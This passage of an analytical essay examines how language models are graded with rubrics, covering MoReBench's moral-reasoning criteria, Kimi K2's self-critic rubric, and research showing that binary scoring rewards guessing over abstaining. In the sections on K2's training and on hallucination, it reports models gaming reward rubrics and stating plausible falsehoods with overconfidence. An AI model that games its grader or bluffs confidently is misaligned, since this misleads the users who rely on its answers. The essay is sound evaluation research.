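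That description is too strong, because GPT-5.5 played all five experts. The finding shows that human authors and GPT-5.5 disagree about what is essential, but not who is right. Some of the correlations may also have fallen below zero by chance. If the simulated experts were even roughly right, though, it is worrying that in the average rubric an answer could fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight and still keep 95% of the marks.

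### One expert judgement, rewritten as criteria

Suppose a mill delivers flour late and costs a bakery £6,000 in profit. No other mill can supply the bakery, and the bakery's owner asks whether to sue.

Letter A opens by saying that the mill broke the contract, but that the bakery could lose its only supplier if it sues, so the owner should first ask for a credit on future orders. Letter B explains for two pages how to recover the £6,000 and gives the same advice about the supplier in its last two lines. A lawyer reads Letter B and says, "It's right on the law, but I wouldn't send it. The risk of losing the mill should decide the advice, and here it's an afterthought."

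The letters, the verdict and the rubric are invented. The criteria follow the rules above, including Maloo's demand for a mechanism.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the late delivery broke the contract | 8 | yes | yes |
| Puts the recoverable loss at about £6,000 | 6 | no | yes |
| States that suing may cost the bakery its only supplier | 8 | yes | yes |
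| Recommends asking for a credit before suing | 8 | yes | yes |
| Explains that this advice follows from the bakery's dependence on the mill | 6 | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **1.00** |

The lawyer prefers Letter A, but the rubric prefers Letter B. Her complaint was about order and proportion, and no criterion covers either.

She could add the criterion "gives the supply risk enough prominence", but graders would disagree about what is enough. She could instead require the risk to appear in the first paragraph, which anyone can check, but this would penalise a good letter that opens with a paragraph on the law and then turns to the mill. In RIFT's terms, the first criterion is subjective and the second is rigid. A longer rubric might do better, but she would have to foresee every way a letter can get the emphasis wrong. Much of her expertise may be tacit, meaning she can recognise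 a badly judged letter without being able to state a general rule for it.

The rules still make scores easier to dispute. The owner or another lawyer can point to the criterion or weight they reject, whereas "I wouldn't send it" gives them little to check. Separate criteria also help locate a model's weaknesses. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped criteria by the skill they test, GPT-5 met 64% of those on advanced corporate and international tax law and Grok 4 met 16%, and an overall grade would have hidden most of that difference.

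Evidence on consistency is mixed. Maloo cites earlier OpenAI work in which language models judged specific claims more accurately than whole answers, but Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a single rating based on the whole rubric.

### Comparing whole answers

Comparative judgement does without a list of criteria. A judge reads two complete answers and chooses the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

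$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}},$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the answers' positions on the scale. If lawyers choose Letter A in three comparisons out of four, it sits about 1.1 points above Letter B, since $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The lawyers can give weight to order and proportion without having to define them.

The drawback is that lawyers don't give reasons for their choices. A lawyer may choose a letter for its better advice, shorter length or more confident tone, and each choice counts the same on the scale. Akyürek and colleagues object that preference-based rankings are coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. Comparisons also don't remove disagreement among experts. If half the lawyers prefer each letter, the model rates the two equally, although no lawyer may think they are equally good.

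Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, using either a reward model built from pairwise preferences or rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone. The preference-trained version won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger model, and the rubric-trained version won 21.7%. The two versions scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.304 and 0.300.

The researchers got the best results by combining the methods. They showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong answers and asked it to revise the rubric to distinguish between them. Training on the revised rubrics raised the win rate to 34.4% and the HealthBench score to 0.351. GPT-4.1 also supplied the preferences and judged which responses won, so the experiment can't show how well either method captures human expertise.

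In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. A lawyer could compare the two letters about the mill in the same way and see that the rubric had left out emphasis, but she would still have to write a criterion for it that was neither vague nor too strict.

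## Philosophers' rubrics for moral reasoning

Two lawyers may disagree about how to help the bakery, but both want it to recover its money and keep its supplier. In a moral dilemma, competent people can also disagree about what matters most, so a rubric that gave points for a particular decision would take a side. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, mostly leave the decision open and grade how a model reasons towards it. Their benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* calls MoReBench the most methodologically ambitious of the tests it reviews.

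### The experts and their instructions

The team, which included researchers at Scale AI, recruited 53 experts. About 64% had a doctorate, and the others had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. Forty-seven of the experts came from the United States (29), the United Kingdom (9), Canada (6), and Australia and New Zealand (3 combined). None came from Africa or the Middle East.

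The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and has to act itself in the rest. Many of the longer dilemmas were expanded from shorter ones by a language model that was prompted to make the choice "very difficult to decide".

For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A second expert could add, change or delete criteria, and the researchers then reviewed the result. The experts also sorted the criteria into five dimensions. The last two columns of the table below show how often, on average, 14 models satisfied the criteria.

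| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Logical process | How the considerations combine to support the conclusion | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Available actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Clear process | Clear, systematic and well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
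| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The instructions required rubrics to be "as theory-neutral as possible". Reviewers had to remove criteria that "assume controversial normative claims", meaning claims that a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. Each criterion also had to be both "reflected in most good responses to the provided case" and "highly specific to the moral case you are working with". A criterion can meet both requirements, but an expert who works hard to make it specific will often write one that most good responses don't reflect.

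Staying neutral about the method of reasoning is harder. Under the instructions, a logical response assigns weights or priority rules to the considerations. A Kantian might object that some duties rule out an option before any weighing begins, and an Aristotelian might object that a wise person can see what to do without ranking anything. The minimum of 20 criteria also suits philosophers who think many considerations bear on every case, because a response that treats one consideration as decisive would earn few points.

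### Scoring one dilemma

The score is the usual weighted share, except that negative weights count by their size:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, r_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $r_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. A response satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes and a negative one by avoiding it. If $r_j$ meant only that the response does what the criterion describes, harmful advice would raise the score. (The paper gives $r_j$ the values 1 and −1, which would put scores between −1 and 1, but the published scores fit 1 and 0.)

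A blank response would score about 0.10 on MoReBench because it satisfies every negative criterion, and these criteria carry about 10% of the total weight. HealthBench's formula would give it zero. The fact that a blank response satisfies negative criteria may also partly explain why models do so well on harmlessness.

Chiu and colleagues print the full rubric for one dilemma. The user is leading a Himalayan expedition to collect medical data. Near the summit Alex, the most reliable climber, becomes mildly confused and slow to react. Maya, a physiologist and a close friend of Alex's, wants to go on and offers to monitor him. A rescue would be nearly impossible, and turning back would lose the season's data. Suppose a model answers:

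"Turn back now. Confusion at this altitude can be the first sign of fatal brain swelling, nobody could rescue Alex from higher up, and no data is worth a life."

This answer and its marks are invented, but the 20 criteria are from the published rubric.

| Criteria, grouped by subject | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict between research and safety (4 criteria) | 11 | 9 |
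| Further risks of going on, including to the leader's reputation (4) | 10 | 0 |
| Costs of turning back: a medical treatment, funding, reputations (3) | 7 | 0 |
| Maya's wishes (2) | 5 | 0 |
| Alex is the strongest climber (1) | 2 | 0 |
| The implications of each option need considering (1) | 2 | 0 |
| A clear conclusion that fits the reasons and values given (3) | 8 | 8 |
| Avoids calling one option universally correct, and avoids leaving Alex behind (2) | 6 | 6 |
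| **Total** | **51** | **23** |

This answer scores 0.45. An experienced guide might prefer it to a longer one, because the team has only minutes to decide. Most of the missing points are for considerations that a sensible leader could dismiss without comment, such as the researchers' reputations. This is a strong form of the norm of explicitness, since a response earns nothing for rightly ignoring a consideration.

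Some of the criteria are doubtful. The dilemma describes Alex as the most reliable climber, not the strongest. The first group covers much the same point four times, although the instructions forbid overlap. A response also loses 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct, so the rubric would treat it as seriously harmful to say that a confused climber must always go down, though a mountain doctor might well say so.

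The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, matched an expert's verdicts with a macro F1 of 0.772, slightly better than the 0.749 between two experts. The paper reports a kappa of 0.75 between the experts and calls this excellent agreement. But a macro F1 of 0.749 normally corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, so the agreement was moderate unless the two figures were calculated from different verdicts.

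### Explicitness and the length of the answer

For the main results, Chiu and colleagues scored models' reasoning traces. Companies such as OpenAI and Google usually release only summaries of these traces, so for their models the judge read the summaries. Those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 out of 100, the lowest of the 14 models, while its final responses scored 74.3, the fifth highest.

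One dilemma concerns a chess academy whose students rely too much on an AI tutor. A criterion gives 2 points for considering that stunted thinking will lead to worse tournament results. Gemini's summary mentioned the need to find out where the tutor was hindering learning, but failed because it didn't connect this to tournaments. GPT-5-mini passed after noting that coaches worried about critical thinking and that a championship was close. Both facts are in the dilemma, so GPT-5-mini earned the points largely by repeating the question.

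A model may also use its trace to plan its answer. Claude Opus 4.1's traces satisfied 32.3% of the criteria on helpful outcomes, while its final responses satisfied 67.4%. In one published example, the trace ends with a plan to give a balanced analysis, and the judge marked the trace down for offering no actionable steps.

Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family:

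| Model | Average trace length (characters) | Score | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,272 | 50.9 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (smaller) | 1,898 | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,272 | 50.8 | 39.9 |
| GPT-oss-20b (smaller) | 2,338 | 57.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3,164 | 69.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B (smaller) | 3,691 | 70.3 | 19.0 |

Chiu and colleagues suggest that a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, while a smaller one has to spell out steps that earn points. Their length correction partly supports this. They multiply the average score by 1,000 and divide by the average length in characters, so GPT-oss-120b gets 50.8 × 1,000 / 1,272 = 39.9. After the correction, the largest model leads in all three families above and among the GPT-5 models. In Google's Gemini family, the mid-sized model leads both before and after the correction.

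The correction is too crude to settle the question, because a score can't rise above 100 but the penalty for length keeps growing. A perfect trace of 4,000 characters would get 25, less than a trace of 1,000 characters that satisfied 26% of the rubric. The correction also rewards very short answers too much. A model that wrote 100 harmless but useless characters about every dilemma would satisfy the negative criteria and score about 9.8 before the correction and about 98 after it, while no model in the test scored above 41.

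Length also explains less of the difference in scores than the correction implies. Across the 14 models' published averages, trace length and score have a correlation of only about 0.3. The correlation is about 0.75 for final responses, but it falls to about 0.1 without the two Claude models, which wrote the shortest responses and scored lowest. Giving every model the same word limit would be fairer than correcting for length. Chiu and colleagues similarly asked three models for about 500 words each when testing their judges.

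There is a reasonable case for grading what models write down, because written reasoning can strongly influence a decision. In a further experiment, Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' traces with arguments by human experts. The models changed their decision 81–92% of the time when the argument supported the opposite choice, compared with 1–10% when it supported the choice they had already made. But the experiment doesn't show that a model's own trace contains everything behind its decision, and the explicitness criteria work well only if it does. *Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the benchmark will reveal less about how models reason as newer models write down less of their reasoning.

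### Arguments for opposite conclusions

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favour one decision by having experts argue both sides of 30 of the dilemmas. Six experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly chosen option, and five others wrote equally good arguments for the opposite option. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.56$).

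The comparison uses only thirty cases, and the reported statistics imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

The random choice of option is a more serious problem. Suppose the Himalayan rubric favours turning back by 20 points. The argument for turning back was equally likely to come from either group, so across many dilemmas such biases would cancel out in each group's average, even if every rubric had one. The test can show whether one group's arguments scored higher, but not whether individual rubrics are neutral. A better test would measure the score gap between the two arguments in each dilemma and compare it with the gap between two experts' arguments for the same option.

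The first six experts also wrote weaker arguments, to test whether the rubrics could tell good reasoning from bad. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, the rubrics could do this but had trouble separating medium from high quality. The instructions defined a low-quality argument as one with, among other things, a quick decision and many affected people left out, and a high-quality one as a thorough analysis of all relevant considerations. The rubrics reward these same norms, and nobody wrote a short, decisive and wise argument, so the result does little to show whether the norms are right.

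Chiu and colleagues also had experts write rubrics for 150 other examples, each within one of five moral theories, and told the models which theory to use. On average, the traces scored:

- 65.9 for Kantian ethics, which is based on duties and respect for persons
- 64.8 for act utilitarianism, which favours the action with the best overall consequences
- 62.6 for Scanlon's contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject
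- 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- 56.7 for Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from a bargain between self-interested people

They describe this as partiality towards the first two theories and suggest that training methods may be responsible. But each theory had its own 30 examples and its own criteria, so some rubrics may have been harder. Gauthier's theory came last despite having a clear procedure, which counts against the idea that explicit criteria suit theories with a clear procedure and disadvantage virtue ethics.

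### Giving models the philosophers' task

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench understates how well models reason about morality. They first object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good response might mention, while the models had to answer the dilemma, and a good answer normally leaves some of those things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, and had GPT-oss-120b check whether each of the philosophers' criteria made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

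Three leading models wrote rubrics for 100 dilemmas that captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, by weight. The same models' answers to the dilemmas had scored 68.2 to 71.9.

The check may have been too easy, though. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automatic comparison of wording found a close match in the pooled model rubrics for only 53.5% of the philosophers' concepts. That comparison misses matches that use different words, so the true figure probably lies between the two methods' results. Zhu and Lazar could have measured how much of the match was generic by repeating the check with models' rubrics for unrelated dilemmas.

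Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they then counted 5,748 items found only in models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in philosophers'. GPT-5.4 mini sorted these items by subject.

| Subject | Only in models' rubrics | Only in philosophers' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Linking reasons to the conclusion | 816 (14.2%) | 102 (4.0%) |
| Humility about what one knows | 829 (14.4%) | 285 (11.2%) |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 878 (15.3%) | 917 (36.1%) |

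Models wrote many more items about humility than philosophers did, mostly because they wrote more items overall. As a share of each side's items, humility differs by only about three percentage points, and for three of the 11 models the philosophers' share was higher. Other research on model-written rubrics suggests the opposite pattern for modesty. The difference is much larger for items about linking reasons to conclusions, and it remains when measured as a share.

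The philosophers' distinctive items more often concern what would happen in the particular case. In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write an admiring anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric included the possibilities that another journalist would write the article anyway and that the other band members were blameless, while only GPT-5.4's included the unfinished investigation and the need to consult an editor. Both sets are useful, but versions of GPT-5.4's points would fit almost any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra items may not be substantive moral considerations.

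They also treat the models' longer list of unique items as evidence of ability, which is in tension with their plausible claim that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Second, Zhu and Lazar object that many human-written criteria break MoReBench's own rules. Some test more than one thing, though each criterion is supposed to test only one. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the philosopher's criterion requires a response to assess "honestly" whether a small room is both suitable and humane. The model-written version requires it to consider whether campus life would suit the dog. Across 5,181 such pairs, responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4% of the time.

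GPT-5.4 then checked all 11,450 human-written criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the rule that a criterion should fit most good responses. It proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved or replaced that wording. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. The mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

One original criterion, for a case about a person reluctant to take medication, required the response to explain that refusing it "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". GPT-5.4 objected that many good responses would leave this out. The revised criterion requires the response to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and later care. The sentences below are invented.

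| Sentence in a response | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "If you refuse, your therapist may not know what to try next." | met | met |
| "Without medication, you may have to try a more intensive kind of therapy." | not met | met |
| "Think about what refusing would mean for your treatment." | not met | met, if the judge is lenient |

GPT-5.4's objection is fair. The second sentence is at least as useful to the patient as the first, so it should earn some credit. But under the new wording, the third sentence may also earn credit, even though it contains almost no thought.

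Another rewrite changed the subject of the criterion. The original was about the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new one doesn't mention precedent and tests two things at once, the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating.

### How much of the improvement is real

Looser criteria are easier to meet, so some increase was almost certain. The criteria that GPT-5.4 left alone had already passed the check, so they provide a baseline for judging the size of the increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 87% on those criteria. On the changed criteria, their average rose from 58.5% to 96.3%, so the rewriting made the faulty criteria easier to meet than the sound ones. If it had only raised that average to 87%, these models' overall scores would have risen by about 13 points instead of 17. This rough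 estimate suggests that most of the improvement doesn't depend on the rewrites being too lenient.

This depends on GPT-5.4 being right about which criteria were faulty. GPT-5.4 wrote model rubrics, matched them with human ones, judged the human criteria and was itself among the models scored. To test its strictness, Zhu and Lazar had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 check a sample of the same criteria. All three passed fewer human criteria than model criteria. This is reassuring, but all three are language models and may share a bias towards general wording. They unanimously rejected 23.8% of the human criteria, far less than the 44% that Zhu and Lazar changed. GPT-5.4 also rejected about 31% of the model-written criteria.

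The best defence of the original criteria is that Chiu and colleagues told experts to make each criterion highly specific to the case. Zhu and Lazar left that requirement out of the prompt for the check. A philosopher who wrote about the therapist's unclear path was following one instruction at the expense of another.

The new criteria also separate strong models from weak ones less well. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The original rubrics weren't much better, since Gemma had scored 69.7 on them and GPT-5.4 had scored 70.2. It seems more likely that both versions mainly measure whether a response mentions the right things, which small models can do, than that small models reason about these dilemmas almost as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics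 of this kind can't test whether an argument is coherent.

Zhu and Lazar write that without human scores on the same task, nobody can tell whether a model that satisfies 60% of a rubric is better or worse than a person. MoReBench does contain some human scores: the experts' high-quality arguments of around 500 words about the 30 dilemmas averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If Chiu and colleagues scored people and models on the same scale, every model's final responses averaged higher than that, and the lowest average was Claude Sonnet 4's 63.4. Its responses averaged 2,069 characters, which is less than 500 words, so length can't explain its lead. The comparison covers few dilemmas, but it probably supports Zhu and Lazar's main point better than their rewriting experiment does. Trained philosophers writing carefully missed almost half the points in rubrics that other philosophers had written, so a model's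 score of 70 is poor evidence that it reasons badly.

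## Scoring rules for confidence and doubt

A response to the Himalayan dilemma loses 3 points if it calls one option universally correct. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model K2 with a rubric that encourages confidence instead. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), prints the rubric in an appendix, along with Moonshot's warning that it may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions.

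### Kimi K2's rubric for its own answers

For mathematics, logic puzzles and code, Moonshot could reward K2 using automatic checks. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so K2 graded its own work. It wrote several answers to each prompt, then acted as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs against the rubric and ranking them. The rubric has three core criteria:

- clarity and relevance: the answer is concise, avoids long lists, and offers "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice
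- conversational fluency and engagement: the answer keeps the dialogue natural, adds relevant observations and suits the tone of the conversation
- objective and grounded interaction: the answer sticks to the task, without flattering the user or commenting on the question itself

Moonshot added two prescriptive criteria to stop K2 from gaming the reward. An answer must not open with praise for the user or the question, or explain why it is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote criteria for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria could be mandatory, but the critic could still weigh the rubric against its own prior judgement, so the written criteria didn't fully determine which answer won.

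The critic first learned to judge from collections of preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on K2's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. The idea was that learning which proofs and programs are right would also make the critic better at judging essays and advice. This may well help with accuracy, but it is less likely to help with doubt, because a critic learns little from problems with one right answer about how to judge questions that have several reasonable ones.

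The appendix gives two reasons why the rubric may favour confident answers. The prescriptive rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and the rubric rewards decisive answers when users ask for a recommendation or an explanation. Moonshot concludes that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty, but the appendix includes no measurement of how often.

The first reason doesn't match the published rules. Their ban on explaining why an answer is good covers favourable self-assessment, not warnings such as "this may not be accurate". Either the published list is incomplete, or the critic penalised hedges that no published rule forbids. The second reason does match. Suppose someone asks which of two flats to rent and says little about herself. "Take the one on the high street if you can sleep through noise, and the other one if you can't" is better advice than "Take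 the one on the high street", but it would probably lose the comparison because it doesn't give a single answer.

Another part of K2's training worked against overconfidence. A separate judge model looked for sentences with factual claims that K2's source material didn't support, and K2's reward depended partly on the result. But this judge needs source material, and the question about the flats comes with none.

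Moonshot later changed the system. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judge models that grade chat, coding and search in finer detail. They use several alternative rubrics for different tasks so that the model being trained doesn't overfit to one. The report's examples of the values behind the grading include helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail and strict instruction following, but not calibrated uncertainty, which the K2 appendix had named as a possible improvement.

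### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Verifiable rewards have a similar bias, which follows from simple arithmetic. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech examine why models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

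"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models' plausible but false answers begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. By its estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model will invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The paper argues that these errors survive later training because of how models are graded.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best answer is right. A binary grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering then earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at a day of the year has an expected score of 1/365.

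Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

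| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.0 | abstain |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6 | answer |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Without a penalty, the guessing model leads by 70 to 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, its 30 errors lower its score to −20, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

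Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to training. K2's training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose a model abstains four times and guesses four times, and one guess is right. The average reward is 1/8. The right guess is 7/8 above it, and each of the other seven responses is 1/8 below it. The four guesses therefore total 1/2 above average and the four abstentions 1/2 below, so training makes guessing more likely. If every guess had been wrong, all eight rewards would be zero and training would favour neither, so the pressure to guess comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed.

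### Which tests penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These include MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model uses a rubric to score each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers suspect that even there, "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes eight of the ten for the same reason.

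The K2 report shows how this grading hides the difference between mistakes and abstentions. It states that K2 answered 31.0% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score would be the same whether K2 got the other 69% wrong or declined to answer many of them.

Some tests for people penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and older versions of the SAT. They propose adding penalties to the main AI benchmarks and stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. They argue that separate hallucination tests aren't enough, because a model that abstains honestly would still score worse on all the other benchmarks. Stating the confidence threshold also makes comparisons fairer, because one model could then do best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden,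 a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to match it.

Several of the rubrics from 2025 already deduct points for errors, so they set confidence thresholds too, perhaps unintentionally. If a right statement earns $g$ points and a wrong one loses $c$, including the statement raises the expected score when the model's confidence exceeds $c/(g+c)$. In the simplified HealthBench rubric about insulin, safety instructions earn 7 points and fabricated information loses 8. If a false instruction would earn none of the 7 points and incur the penalty, a model maximizes its expected score by including any instruction it is more than 53% sure of, which is a low bar for medical advice.

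Scale's law and finance rubrics can add or subtract at most 10 points for a statement. If a correct statement earns 10 points, the penalty for getting it wrong can't be larger than the reward, so a model gains on average by making the statement whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. To raise that threshold to 90%, a rubric writer has to make the penalty nine times the reward, which the 10-point limit allows only for statements worth about one point.

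DeepSeek's reward for proofs also implies a threshold of 50%. Suppose a proof will score either 1 or 0 and the critique gets full marks. A model that claims success gets 1 if the proof is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that predicts failure gets 0.76 if the proof is right and 0.24 if it is wrong. The expected rewards are equal when the proof has a 50% chance of being right.

Tests can also reward too much abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a 100-question test that gives the model no evidence, so the correct response is always to abstain. A program that refused every question would get full marks. The paper also has a mixed test in which some questions are answerable. On that test, an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking was enough to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they shouldn't, but both models also refused 10%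 of the questions they could have answered. An evaluation needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to show whether a model abstains at the right times.

At least one developer now directly trains a model to abstain from answering. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the LLM360 project, unrelated to Moonshot's K2. For the largest model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train several specialists, including one for following instructions and abstaining, and then merged them.

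### Objections to penalties

Penalties for wrong answers increase the effect of a grader's mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match program can reject a valid answer because its wording isn't on the accepted list. With a penalty of 3, that answer scores −3 instead of 1. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. A model with confidence $p$ then gets credit with probability $0.9p$, so at a threshold of $t = 0.75$ it should answer only if $p$ is above 0.83. At $t = 0.9$ it should never answer, since even a certain model has only a 90% chance of credit. High thresholds therefore need very reliable graders. Judge models that accept some bluffs cause the opposite problem, because they reward guessing.

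Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the test states it. This is reasonable for tests but doesn't help much in ordinary use, where people rarely say how sure they want a model to be and the developer has to choose a default.

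Real answers also don't divide neatly into right, wrong and "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" is a true and fairly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a binary grader gives it no credit. Nor does it give credit to an answer that asks for missing facts, which a model-written rubric discussed in the next section penalises. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their scheme treats small and large errors alike, but they defend three categories as an improvement on two.

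The most important limitation is that the argument concerns incentives. It proves that a test-taker who knows the scoring is binary should guess, but not how many of today's hallucinations come from binary scoring. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which later training on human or AI feedback reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. A penalty helps only if the model's confidence is at least somewhat lower for answers it is likely to get wrong. A model with 95% confidence in a false birthday will still give it at $t = 0.75$.

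### Graders who dislike expressed doubt

Changing the points won't be enough if graders mark doubt down for other reasons. Much of the evidence that they do dates from 2024, and newer judge models may behave differently.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The researchers marked phrases that express certainty ("strengtheners") or doubt ("weakeners"), then compared how often each appeared in the chosen and rejected texts. People tended to reject texts with weakeners, and strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. A reward model similarly scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for statements with strengtheners and even less for those with weakeners.

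So answers did best when they simply stated their claims. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward confidence and penalise admissions of uncertainty. The data on human choices support the second part, but they support the first only if a plain statement counts as confident. Perhaps it should, since readers usually assume that a writer who doesn't hedge is sure.

One weakness of the comparison of chosen and rejected texts is that people and models may hedge more when they know less, so raters could have rejected the hedged answers because they were worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids this problem with a benchmark called EMBER, which tests whether phrases of certainty or doubt change a judge model's verdict when they don't affect whether the answer is correct. Most judge models were biased against both kinds of phrase, and more strongly against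 doubt, which is better evidence that hedging itself lowers scores.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, though to varying degrees. Models trained with RLHF also consistently overstated their confidence across the study's datasets, which included school mathematics and science questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners in their wording, while versions without that training did the reverse. These findings are consistent with the graders' bias reaching the trained model, but comparing models before and after RLHF can't separate that bias from the other effects of the training.

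*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common fault in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. These would catch a confident falsehood, but they wouldn't necessarily stop an expert from preferring a plain true statement to a hedged one, which is often the right preference.

### What calibration adds

A hedge is useful when it appears more often on answers that turn out to be wrong. If a model adds "this may be wrong" to every answer, or to none, readers can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check, so it would be a mistake to reward hedges regardless of where they appear. The audience matters too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. HealthBench's physicians likewise distinguished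 uncertainty that called for hedging from cases with no uncertainty.

Calibration is a better target for a rubric than a set amount of hedging. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. By this standard, hedging on a well-known fact is as much a fault as being certain about a guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models are systematically overconfident.

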